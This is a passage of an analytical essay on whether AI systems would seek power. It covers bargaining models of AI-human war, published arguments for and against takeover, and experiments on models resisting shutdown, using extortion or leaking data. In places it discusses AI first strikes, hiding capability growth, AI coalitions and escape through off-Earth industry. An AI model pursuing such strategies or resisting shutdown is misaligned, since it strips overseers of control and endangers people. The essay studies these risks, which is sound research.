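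| | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| AI takes nothing now and 0.7 later | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| AI takes nothing now and keeps a promise to take only 0.5 later | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides would rather see the promise kept than go to war. But the AI will do better by breaking it in the second period, and humans can foresee this. The most the AI can credibly offer them is 1.3, so they attack. An AI that expects this may try to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving.

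If the AI's chance rose only from 20% to 30%, humans would get at least 0.5 in the second period, for a total of at least 1.5, and they would choose peace. Their choice depends on the size of the increase and on how much of the bargaining range the stronger side can claim later.

Fearon's own version continues forever. One side's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ after the first period, and the other side attacks before the rise if

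δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the attacker's cost of war, in units of one period's stake, and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.99 and c = 20, a rise from 20% to 21% is enough to cause a war, because in the model the rising side can offer extra concessions only in the first period and can claim the whole bargaining range in every later one. If the other side could expect to keep half the range, such a small rise would not lead to war.

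The declining side in this model fears the peace it would have to accept, rather than a later attack. Fearon notes that the rising side may therefore benefit from limiting its own growth. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and preventing systems from improving themselves, because he otherwise expects large, sudden jumps.

Some agreements would themselves shift bargaining power. In Goldstein's examples, an AI that accepts an off-switch has less bargaining power in every later negotiation, as do people who grant an AI the right to improve itself. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more.

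An AI could make its promise more believable by changing its own goals to give weight to what people want. It would then still want to keep the promise after it became stronger. People would need a way to check that the change was real, and checking an AI system's goals is one of the main unsolved problems in AI safety.

### Stakes that the sides cannot divide

Before the Franco-Prussian War, France and Prussia disagreed about which prince should have the Spanish throne, and only one person could have it. Fearon accepts that a stake like this could make war rational but doubts that it often does, because the two sides can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

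Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stake is indivisible. In the original example, a lottery that gave the AI everything with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.4 to humans, while fighting is worth only 0.5 to the AI and 0.2 to humans. The lottery is better than fighting even for an AI that places no value on a partial share.

The loser of the lottery has a reason to reject the result. An AI that loses can still fight and expect 0.5, and humans who lose can fight and expect 0.2. Unless a third party can enforce the lottery, it fails for the same reason as the promise about the second period.

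### Trade and legal rights

A large advantage for whoever attacks first can also make peace unstable. Suppose the AI wins with a chance of 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if humans do. The AI will then refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.7, and humans will refrain only if the AI's share is at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with a similar situation. They assume that people want to shut down or retrain an AI with conflicting goals, that the AI knows this, and that each side can either attack or leave the other alone. The payoffs are illustrative:

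| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, but they chose these partly because a prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case to resolve.

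A contract between the two sides not to attack each other wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size.

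In one model, each exchange between humans and an AI is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 available from a successful surprise attack. Owning property would also give an AI something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it from breaking the law. An AI that already expects people to shut it down has no such reason to obey.

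The model ignores discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. This holds only for extremely patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3,000, so it never reaches 5,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994.

Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side expects to do better by cooperating only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%.

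A more serious problem is that the model fixes the prize for a successful attack at 5,000 while letting the gains from trade grow without limit. A victorious AI's wealth could also keep growing, because it could go on using what it had seized. The relevant comparison is between what people's cooperation would add to the AI's wealth over time and what their resources would add if the AI seized them.

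Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the claim that trade can make people more peaceful, but the groups studied had broadly similar abilities, and neither could easily have replaced the other's work with its own.

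### What people could offer a far more capable AI

An AI that is better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. Suppose an hour of its computing time earns $1,000 when spent on research, and a repair would take the AI one hour and a person ten. The AI still gains by paying a person less than $1,000 for the repair, because it can spend that hour on research. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it could keep trade worthwhile long after AI systems surpass people.

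But if the AI could build a robot that did the repair for $50, it would pay a person no more than that. It might also earn more from the land and energy that keep the person alive than it saves by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade may stop protecting people if energy limits the AI's production. They also accept that the incentive disappears for an AI that would lose almost nothing by attacking and had no use for human work.

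Goldstein likewise excludes systems dramatically stronger than humanity from his analysis, comparing them to people who step on anthills. A commenter on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* had always pictured an AI catastrophe as more like a hurricane or an asteroid strike, which nobody can negotiate with, than a conflict with vastly superior rivals. The commenter accepted that such rivals were also possible, but thought bargaining would then be only a minor part of survival, as it would be for ants facing people.

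People might instead live on income from property, as many retired people do. AI systems that wanted secure property for themselves might then uphold laws that also protected human owners, because they feared losing their own next. This gives them a reason for restraint only if they can't agree on a rule that protects their property but not people's. Human groups have often respected property among themselves while seizing it from outsiders.

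AI systems may also find it easier to make agreements with one another. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Suppose humans have 0.4 of the total and two AIs have 0.3 each. If the AIs joined forces, they would have a 0.9 chance of taking everything, which they would split evenly, and each would lose 0.05 in the attempt. Each would then expect 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it already has. Humans could prevent the alliance by offering each AI 0.41, which would leave humans 0.18. That is still better for them than a war they would probably lose, but the offer works only if the AIs trust it at least as much as they trust each other.

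### Agreements that one side outgrows

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes that an AI that wants independence could, as an alternative to confrontation, cooperate with people while building its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars. In terms of Saklakov's model, the chance of shutdown would fall as the AI came to depend less on Earth. An early confrontation would also set the AI back more, because it would lose access to factories and parts it still needed.

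This gives the AI a reason to be peaceful at first. But industry beyond human reach would also make the AI more likely to win a later war, so the plan creates the kind of power shift that can lead people to attack early. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't exploit a later chance to take over.

The bargaining range also shifts in the AI's favor as it grows stronger. Suppose its chance of winning reaches 0.99 and the losses it expects from fighting fall to the equivalent of 0.001 of the total resources. If it values resources in proportion to the amount, it will accept no less than 0.989 of the total, which leaves people with at most 1.1%. That could still be a lot, since 1.1% of the Sun's output is more than ten million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But people would receive it only if the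 AI still found fighting slightly worse than sharing, and any further fall in its expected losses would reduce their share.

Other goals are easier to satisfy. If an AI's utility stops rising at 0.1% of the total and it already has that much, becoming stronger gives it no reason to take more. It would break the agreement only if it thought its 0.1% would be safer under its own control.

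## Arguments that move from a common incentive to catastrophe

Bostrom made the best-known argument for catastrophe in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on whether doom is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. As summarized on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by being first, and could then shape the future of all life that began on Earth. The next premise is the orthogonality thesis, which means that nobody can count on the machine's goals being friendly. The last is instrumental convergence, which means that the machine will probably have reason to take resources and remove threats, whatever its goals are.

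Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that only wants to calculate digits of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. People might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Gallow also notes that Bostrom writes cautiously, never setting out a careful argument and saying only that "we can begin to see the outlines" of one.

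The philosopher Gregor Betz gives a more formal version in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), which concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. One of his premises, which he labels "Superpower", is that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. The weaker the incentive to seize control, the more the argument depends on this premise.

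### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into smaller steps. Thorstad restates them with labels. By 2070:

- Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
- Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them.
- Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems with the intended goals than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
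- Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- Disempowerment: this problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so readers can assign each a probability and multiply these to get the probability that all the premises are true. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that Carlsmith's own estimate of the risk by 2070 was above 10%.

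Suppose someone gives the other five premises a combined probability of 40%. The probability of all six is then 32% if Power-Seeking has a probability of 80%, but 4% if it has a probability of 10%. So the strength of the incentive can change the conclusion a lot, even if their view of the other premises stays the same.

Carlsmith's report supports Power-Seeking by observing that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so agents with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain it, "other things equal". This supports the claim that the incentive is common across goals. But other things are often not equal, and the premise depends on what share of goals would still favour seeking power given the drawbacks real systems would face.

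In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith admitted that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now lists three kinds of conditions for an AI system to seek power in the way the argument describes:

- It has to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve seizing power.
- It has to care about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
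- Seizing power has to be its best option overall, which depends on the four factors in his framework.

How far ahead a system plans matters because the benefits of power take time to arrive. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it might not have time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that plan over an unlimited future, though running a company for five years would already require planning fairly far ahead. He expects advanced agents to meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, by default. He thinks the case for the last one is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents.

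### Power is useful but expensive

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had raised this problem three years earlier in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), using romance as an example. She thinks taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort or resources. But it would be extremely hard and take enormous resources, so it would be a laughable way to pursue romance or almost any other human goal.

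She accepts that taking over is probably easier for an AI system than for her. She calls it a "quantitative empirical question" whether the difference is large enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one. If it is not, superintelligent systems might try to maximise Amazon's market share within the law, because murdering everyone would never be the best way to sell more. People would then buy an enormous amount from Amazon.

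In the terms used here, Grace accepts that prevalence is high but doubts that the share at a realistic cost is high. Some of her other objections give reasons to think the cost will stay high. She argues that people owe most of their power to the knowledge and organisation of their society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. On this argument, a single system somewhat smarter than a person is unlikely to outdo a whole society.

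(Grace adds that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, so this argument gives less comfort once there are many of them.)

Grace also applies the argument for catastrophe to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do things no individual can, and seek power, but few people think they will end humanity. Perhaps that is because they consist of people, or because they aren't smart or single-minded enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then mention those differences. This seems fair, and at least one of them affects how hard it is to take power. A company would need thousands of employees to go along with overthrowing a government, while an AI system might need none.

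#### Will the price fall?

Researchers replying to Grace argued that people will keep building more capable systems because some of the things they want, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition also makes other tasks harder over time. A system that places political adverts well might win one election, but in the next it would have to beat a rival party's system. A goal that humanity can't yet achieve requires plans nobody has thought of, and the researchers expect most such plans to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They argued that some system will eventually be capable enough to take over.

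This reply gives a reason to expect that taking over will become easier as systems become more capable, but greater ability also improves an agent's alternatives. Suppose a weak system can achieve 20% of its goal by legal means and a much stronger one can achieve 95%. The stronger system is better at taking over but has only 5% left to gain by it. For a goal like selling goods to people, the improvement in legal alternatives could well outweigh the greater ability to take over. For a goal like filling the galaxy with paperclips, legal means might never get the system far, so its incentive to take over would remain strong.

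One commenter objected that the ability needed for a takeover also rises, because people learn to control AI systems and can use some of them to watch others. The conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 Spanish soldiers. A modern soldier has far better weapons but can't conquer a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. One of the researchers agreed that the reply hadn't dealt with this well. He still worried that capabilities might jump too quickly for society to adapt, or that people might gradually lose control of an economy they still owned on paper.

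If people lost control gradually, AI systems could gain power without much of the effort that Grace describes. Bales and colleagues point out that people might hand over power voluntarily because AI systems do useful work, for example if armies let AI systems control drones. A system with a weak incentive to seek power might accept it when offered, even if the system would never fight for it. But anyone who argued for catastrophe on this basis would need to explain why people kept offering power and what the systems would do with it.

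Human behaviour is also limited evidence of how hard it would be to take over the world. Another reply to Grace noted that almost no competent person is trying to destroy the world, so we can't infer much about the difficulty from the fact that nobody has done it. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to takeover. In Grace's romance example, she has two reasons not to try. She would almost certainly fail, and she would lose most of what she wanted if she succeeded. Only the first reason is likely to disappear as ability increases.

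### From helpful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments for catastrophe often conflate. The first two are the halves of Bostrom's sentence: Goal Realization (power would help with a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power). The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity.

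Many people work for a salary, which is an ordinary case of Goal Pursuit. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad says people don't seek it partly because they would fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that neither informal arguments nor theorems have established it.

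#### How badly misaligned?

The informal argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity to make people drink more of it.

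He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent cares much less than it should about people losing their power. In "rapid swamping", the agent can achieve so much of some other goal that the benefit outweighs its concern for people.

Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and human disempowerment at minus a billion. It will leave people in charge if taking over would let it make only a million more paperclips, but with the same values it will take over if that would let it make a trillion more. So an agent can behave well when the stakes are small and still be dangerous when they are large. An agent whose utility from paperclips levelled off below a billion would never take over to make more of them.

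Defenders of the argument have many examples of AI systems with the wrong goals. Designers once rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

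Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but says the real ones mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the degree the argument requires. He also put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which refused to give people tumours and explained why it would be wrong. Its answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do if it could carry out the plan, because an agent can understand a human value without sharing it.

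#### What the theorems leave out

Among the theorems, Thorstad mainly criticizes the work of Turner and colleagues on shuffled rewards. He argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but doesn't show that the agent would start trying.

Power in these theorems also means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for the step from keeping options open to taking everything.

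He illustrates his doubts about counting shuffled goals with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Shuffling the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the share of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. Together with the Dreamland example, this suggests that the number of bad outcomes is weak evidence of what a trained agent will want.

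Bales and colleagues similarly argue that the debate should be about whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, and that human intentions, training methods and the limits of technology will constrain those goals. They make the same criticism of sceptics like Gallow, whose results assume random desires.

#### Possible answers to Thorstad

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", but the argument for catastrophe doesn't require such a broad claim. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If one very capable system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger could be real even if a claim about most agents were false.

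One could also reply to Thorstad's example that he refrains from robbing a bank because he cares about other people and the law, and a badly misaligned agent might lack those values. Thorstad could answer that someone still has to show that such agents are likely. The disagreement is then mostly about how well training works, which instrumental convergence can't settle.

A defender could also say that the agent doesn't have to aim at disempowering humans. An agent that only wanted to be certain that nobody would ever switch it off would have to make sure that nobody could, and in practice that might mean controlling the people who run its computers, its power supply and the police. This partly answers the objection that avoiding shutdown is a separate matter. But the argument depends on the agent wanting certainty. Reducing the risk of shutdown from 10% to 1% might take only a backup copy,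 and an agent could reasonably decide not to start a war to remove the last 1%.

### When takeover is easy

A weak incentive to seek power can lead more directly to catastrophe if the system has a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger condition, in which the system can take over extremely easily and in an extremely wide variety of ways. He thinks much of the classic literature assumes something like this.

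As the break-even formula implies, an agent that is almost certain to succeed can ignore what failure would be like. It also has many routes to choose from, so it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking. Seeking control of the world is then worthwhile if the agent values that control even slightly more than its best alternative.

#### How certain is certain enough?

The weaker the incentive, the closer to certainty the agent has to be. Suppose a failed attempt would lose it half of its utility range compared with not trying:

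| Gain from a successful takeover | Highest chance of failure the agent would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% |
| One billionth | Two in a billion |

An advantage that made success 99% likely would be enough for the first two agents but not for the others. So a weak incentive is enough only if the chance of failure is even smaller. It is hard to imagine any agent being so sure of beating humanity, at least on its first attempt, that it put its chance of failure at two in a billion or less. An agent that expected to lose little by failing could tolerate more risk.

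#### Many routes and one prohibition

Carlsmith distinguishes being likely to succeed from having many routes to power, though he expects the two to go together. An agent that is likely to succeed has little reason to fear failure, and its inhibitions are less likely to rule out every route if it has many. For example, if an agent has ten routes and its inhibitions leave each one open with an independent chance of 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one is open. With 50 routes, the chance is 99.5%.

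AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An agent with a rule against lying might mislead people in a way that its own idea of lying doesn't cover. But this calculation assumes inhibitions apply to each route separately. An aversion to the result, such as people losing control of their future, would apply to all 50 routes at once. Carlsmith suggests that developers with really good control over a system's inhibitions could also rule out manipulation, hacking and takeover itself, and that the problem might then not be so hard in practice.

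#### Does ease settle the costs?

Gallow objects that saying a superintelligence would lose little by seeking power assumes something about its desires. A decisive strategic advantage answers only part of this objection. It makes failure unlikely whatever the agent wants, but the agent might still mind harming people, or prefer a world in which they stayed in charge.

Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without any drawbacks, then power is bound to be useful. Birthday candles without any drawbacks are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. He adds that even having more options can have drawbacks, because choosing between them takes time and other people may resent the extra options.

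A defender can reply that control of the world would help with far more goals than candles would, and would help much more. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how strong the incentive is, and assuming that takeover has no downside doesn't establish it.

#### Near-absolute power

Real agents are very unlikely to have the absolute power that Tarsney describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. But he argues that power close to absolute is nearly as attractive, since small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in its expected utility.

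If an agent had a 99% chance of bringing about whatever outcome it chose and a 1% chance of getting its worst outcome, its expected utility would be 0.99. It would want this power if its expected utility without it were 0.5, but would refuse it if its expected utility without it were 0.995.

Tarsney contrasts such cases with a world that has many powerful agents, much like the human world today. Even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power. Seeking more power is risky and can rule out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. He thinks that in such a world instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

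Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Suppose some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, and all are so meek that they would accept anyone else's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different things and refused to give way. So even an agent that was certain to want near-absolute power would threaten people only if its plans conflicted with theirs, it used harmful means, or its having so much power was itself a catastrophe for them.

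#### Will any system have such an advantage?

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But slightly weaker AI systems would have changed the world before that agent arrived, and some of them might have spent a long time improving computer security and testing ways to monitor it. Other developers' systems would also be improving quickly.

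These defences depend on the other systems doing their jobs. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability condition" for any situation where humanity keeps its power only because its efforts to restrict AI systems succeed or because the systems choose not to seize it. He thinks people may well avoid giving one system a decisive strategic advantage, but that this broader vulnerability looks much harder to avoid. In the broader case, though, a system that seeks power may have a serious chance of failing, so a weak incentive is no longer enough.

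### Would a superintelligence leave people a small share?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because it had the resources of the solar system. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by less than a billionth (about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, would lose the same fraction by giving someone $77.18, and Yudkowsky says Arnault wouldn't give you that money just because he is rich.

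A small cost isn't a reason to pay it, so someone who doesn't care about you at all will keep the $77. A reader of the forum version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, quotes a sentence that explicitly limits the prediction to superintelligences that "don't care about you".

An agent that valued the survival of life on Earth at even a billionth of its income would leave the gap, because the sunlight is worth only about half that much. Losing control over the rest of the solar system could still be a catastrophe for humanity, but people would be alive. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's concern for people is exactly zero or merely tiny. Instrumental convergence doesn't help settle this, because it concerns only what is useful for other goals.

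Arnault doesn't search strangers' pockets for $77, because the risk of getting caught would outweigh the gain. A tiny risk of losing everything else would likewise outweigh the gain from taking the Earth's sunlight, so Yudkowsky's conclusion requires an agent that has almost nothing to fear from people.

On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give other reasons for a superintelligence to disempower people. They argue that one of its priorities would be to stop people from interfering with it through actions such as using nuclear weapons near its infrastructure, and from building other powerful AI systems that could compete with it. Until it had done so, it would have an incentive to hide what it was doing.

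These reasons can be far stronger than the agent's reason to take the sunlight. Suppose that people, if left alone, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a rival that would take half of the agent's resources. Preventing this would be worth 0.05% of those resources, which is about a million times as much as the Earth's sunlight.

But this incentive is strongest while people are still dangerous, which is also when an attempt to disempower them is more likely to fail. Once the agent is so far ahead that it can't fail, people threaten it less, so it gains less by removing them. It might also be able to prevent them from building a rival without killing them, for example by controlling their access to advanced computer chips. This would still disempower humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to conclude that everyone dies. That reason could be that the agent wants the sunlight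 and other resources on Earth, if it doesn't care about people at all.

### One strongly motivated system among many

Another reply to Grace is that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely at least one of them will build a system with an unusually strong drive for control. Even if most of the other systems only made films or directed traffic, that wouldn't help much unless people also knew that those systems could stop the one seeking control.

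If each system has a 1% chance of having a strong enough incentive to seek power, and the systems' goals are independent, the chance that at least one of n systems has it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for ten systems, 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500. With enough systems, an incentive that is rare across possible goals is therefore almost certain to occur in at least one.

#### Copies are not independent

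Developers run many copies of the same model, and Carlsmith expects copies to be highly correlated in whether they are aligned. If a hundred copies have identical goals, either all of them have a strong enough incentive or none do, so the chance that any of them does is still 1%. He thinks that successive generations of a model, versions with different final training, and models that different companies train by similar methods are probably somewhat correlated too.

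On average, one system in a hundred is dangerous with or without copying. What changes is whether dangerous systems come one at a time or all together, and this matters if a takeover needs several of them:

| 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of a strong enough incentive | At least one has it | At least five have it |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 0.3% |
| Ten different models, ten copies of each | 10% | 10% |
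| Copies of one model | 1% | 1% |

Independence is worse for people if one driven system can take over alone. If it takes five, the independent systems are the safest of the three groups, because five of them are very unlikely to be dangerous at once. Copies of the same model may also find it easier to cooperate, since they are likely to share long-term goals. (Carlsmith notes that this isn't guaranteed. Each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would.)

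#### What a group would need

If no system can take over alone, an argument for catastrophe needs further premises. Carlsmith says that for a coordinated takeover, it needs reasons to think the systems could coordinate and would want to. Systems with different goals would have to share what they gained, so each would get less than it would by taking over alone. They might also do better by making a deal with people, as in the bargaining models. If the systems instead act separately, enough of them have to rebel within a short enough time that people can't handle one before the next rebels.

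A share of the world's resources can be much less attractive to an agent than the whole. If ten systems divided the resources equally, an agent that valued them in proportion to their amount would get a tenth of what it would gain by taking them all. An agent that wanted only a thousandth of the total would get everything it wanted, but it would also be easier to satisfy without a takeover.

#### Can the other systems stop it?

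The reply about unusually driven systems also challenges a common reason for optimism. A system that can anticipate a long and clever plan may be capable of making one, so there is some tension in claiming both that most AI systems will be harmless because they don't plan far ahead and that these same systems will protect us by foreseeing whatever a dangerous one might do.

The tension isn't a contradiction, however. Carlsmith points out that many defensive tasks, such as finding hidden weaknesses in computer code or judging whether an action looks suspicious, don't seem to require especially long-term goals. Defence may also be easier than attack in some situations, so weaker systems could restrain a stronger one. Whether there are enough such situations is an empirical question, like the one in Grace's objection.

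Having more systems also can't make up for an incentive that is too weak in every one of them. If the drawbacks of seizing power outweighed the benefits for every goal, no system would try to seize it, however many systems there were.

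## Experiments on AI models and observed incidents

Researchers have started to look for evidence of how strongly existing AI systems are drawn to power, which theorems about possible goals can't establish. They study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually by testing them as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Most of these tests measure how often models seek power, and few measure how much a model would give up to get it.

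### How to measure strength in behaviour

An experiment on the strength of incentives to seek power would hold an agent's goal fixed, vary one term of the break-even formula at a time, and record when the agent's behaviour changes.

For example, researchers could ask an agent to finish an analysis by a deadline and make it possible for the agent to take another team's computing time. They could vary how much the extra time would help, what the agent would lose if someone noticed, or how much of the analysis it could finish without the extra time. The agent's incentive is weak if the risk of losing a small part of the analysis is enough to stop it from taking the time, and strong if it stops only when it risks losing nearly everything.

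A study that runs models through many tasks and records how often they seek power comes closer to measuring prevalence, though it reports a share of runs in situations the researchers chose, not a share of possible goals. A rate of 5% could come from a model with a strong incentive in one task out of 20, or from a model that has a slight incentive in every task but rarely acts on it.

Holding the goal fixed is also hard, because researchers can assign a model a goal but can't be sure the model will adopt it. In one experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models were assigned the goal of maximizing their private payoff, then chose between an action that raised it and one that helped a group. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models always identified the higher private payoff when asked, but Fable still chose to help the group in 97.9% of these decisions and Opus in 46.3%.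 Anyone who assumed that the models cared only about their assigned payoff would badly misjudge what the models stood to gain.

Training also gives models inhibitions, one of the four factors in Carlsmith's framework. A model that never breaks into a computer may have nothing to gain from it, or it may have a lot to gain but be strongly averse to it.

### Tests that count how often models seek power

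Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in fictional companies, varying whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the company was about to replace the model. Some models used extortion or leaked confidential information. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, note that the models' behaviour also depended on whether they had reason to think they were in a test. Switching a threat on and off can show whether it matters to a model, but not how much the model would risk to avoid it.

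Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the researchers told the models that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

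Some models often resisted shutdown, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that conflicting instructions might explain this. If a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to accept shutdown, it may be unclear to the model which instruction takes priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

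Even if some of the resistance was deliberate, we can infer little from it about how strong the incentive to resist was. The visible benefit of staying on was the chance to answer a few more maths problems. A model might resist for such a small benefit because it cares a great deal about finishing, or because resisting has no downside for it. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to give resistance a downside.

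InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues published in 2025, covers more kinds of behaviour, with six groups of tasks on evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies these tasks to successive versions of an open model, OLMo-3. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculate the share that score above 0.5. They caution that such a response doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal or would behave the same way in another context. The score also measures how clearly a response shows the behaviour, not how strong the incentive behind it is. A model could describe a plan to avoid shutdown very clearly without being willing to give up anything for it.

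Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) ran a more realistic test in *SysAdmin*. They had seven models administer a computer system and ran 2,800 tasks under four conditions. In some conditions, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, or that they would review its work for shortcuts. After they corrected for errors by the AI judges, each model's rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. The judges probably didn't miss obvious cases, because they caught every case in a separate trial where the researchers told models to seek power.

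But Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that the models could complete without any extra power, and counted only actions that went beyond what a task required, so the models usually had little to gain from taking more power. The low rates suggest that the models rarely take power they have little use for, but we can't tell from them what the models would do if they needed it. The threat of termination gives the models more to lose if they fail a task, but testing a threat of only one size can't show how much they must stand to lose before they start to seek power.

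### When the official route is blocked

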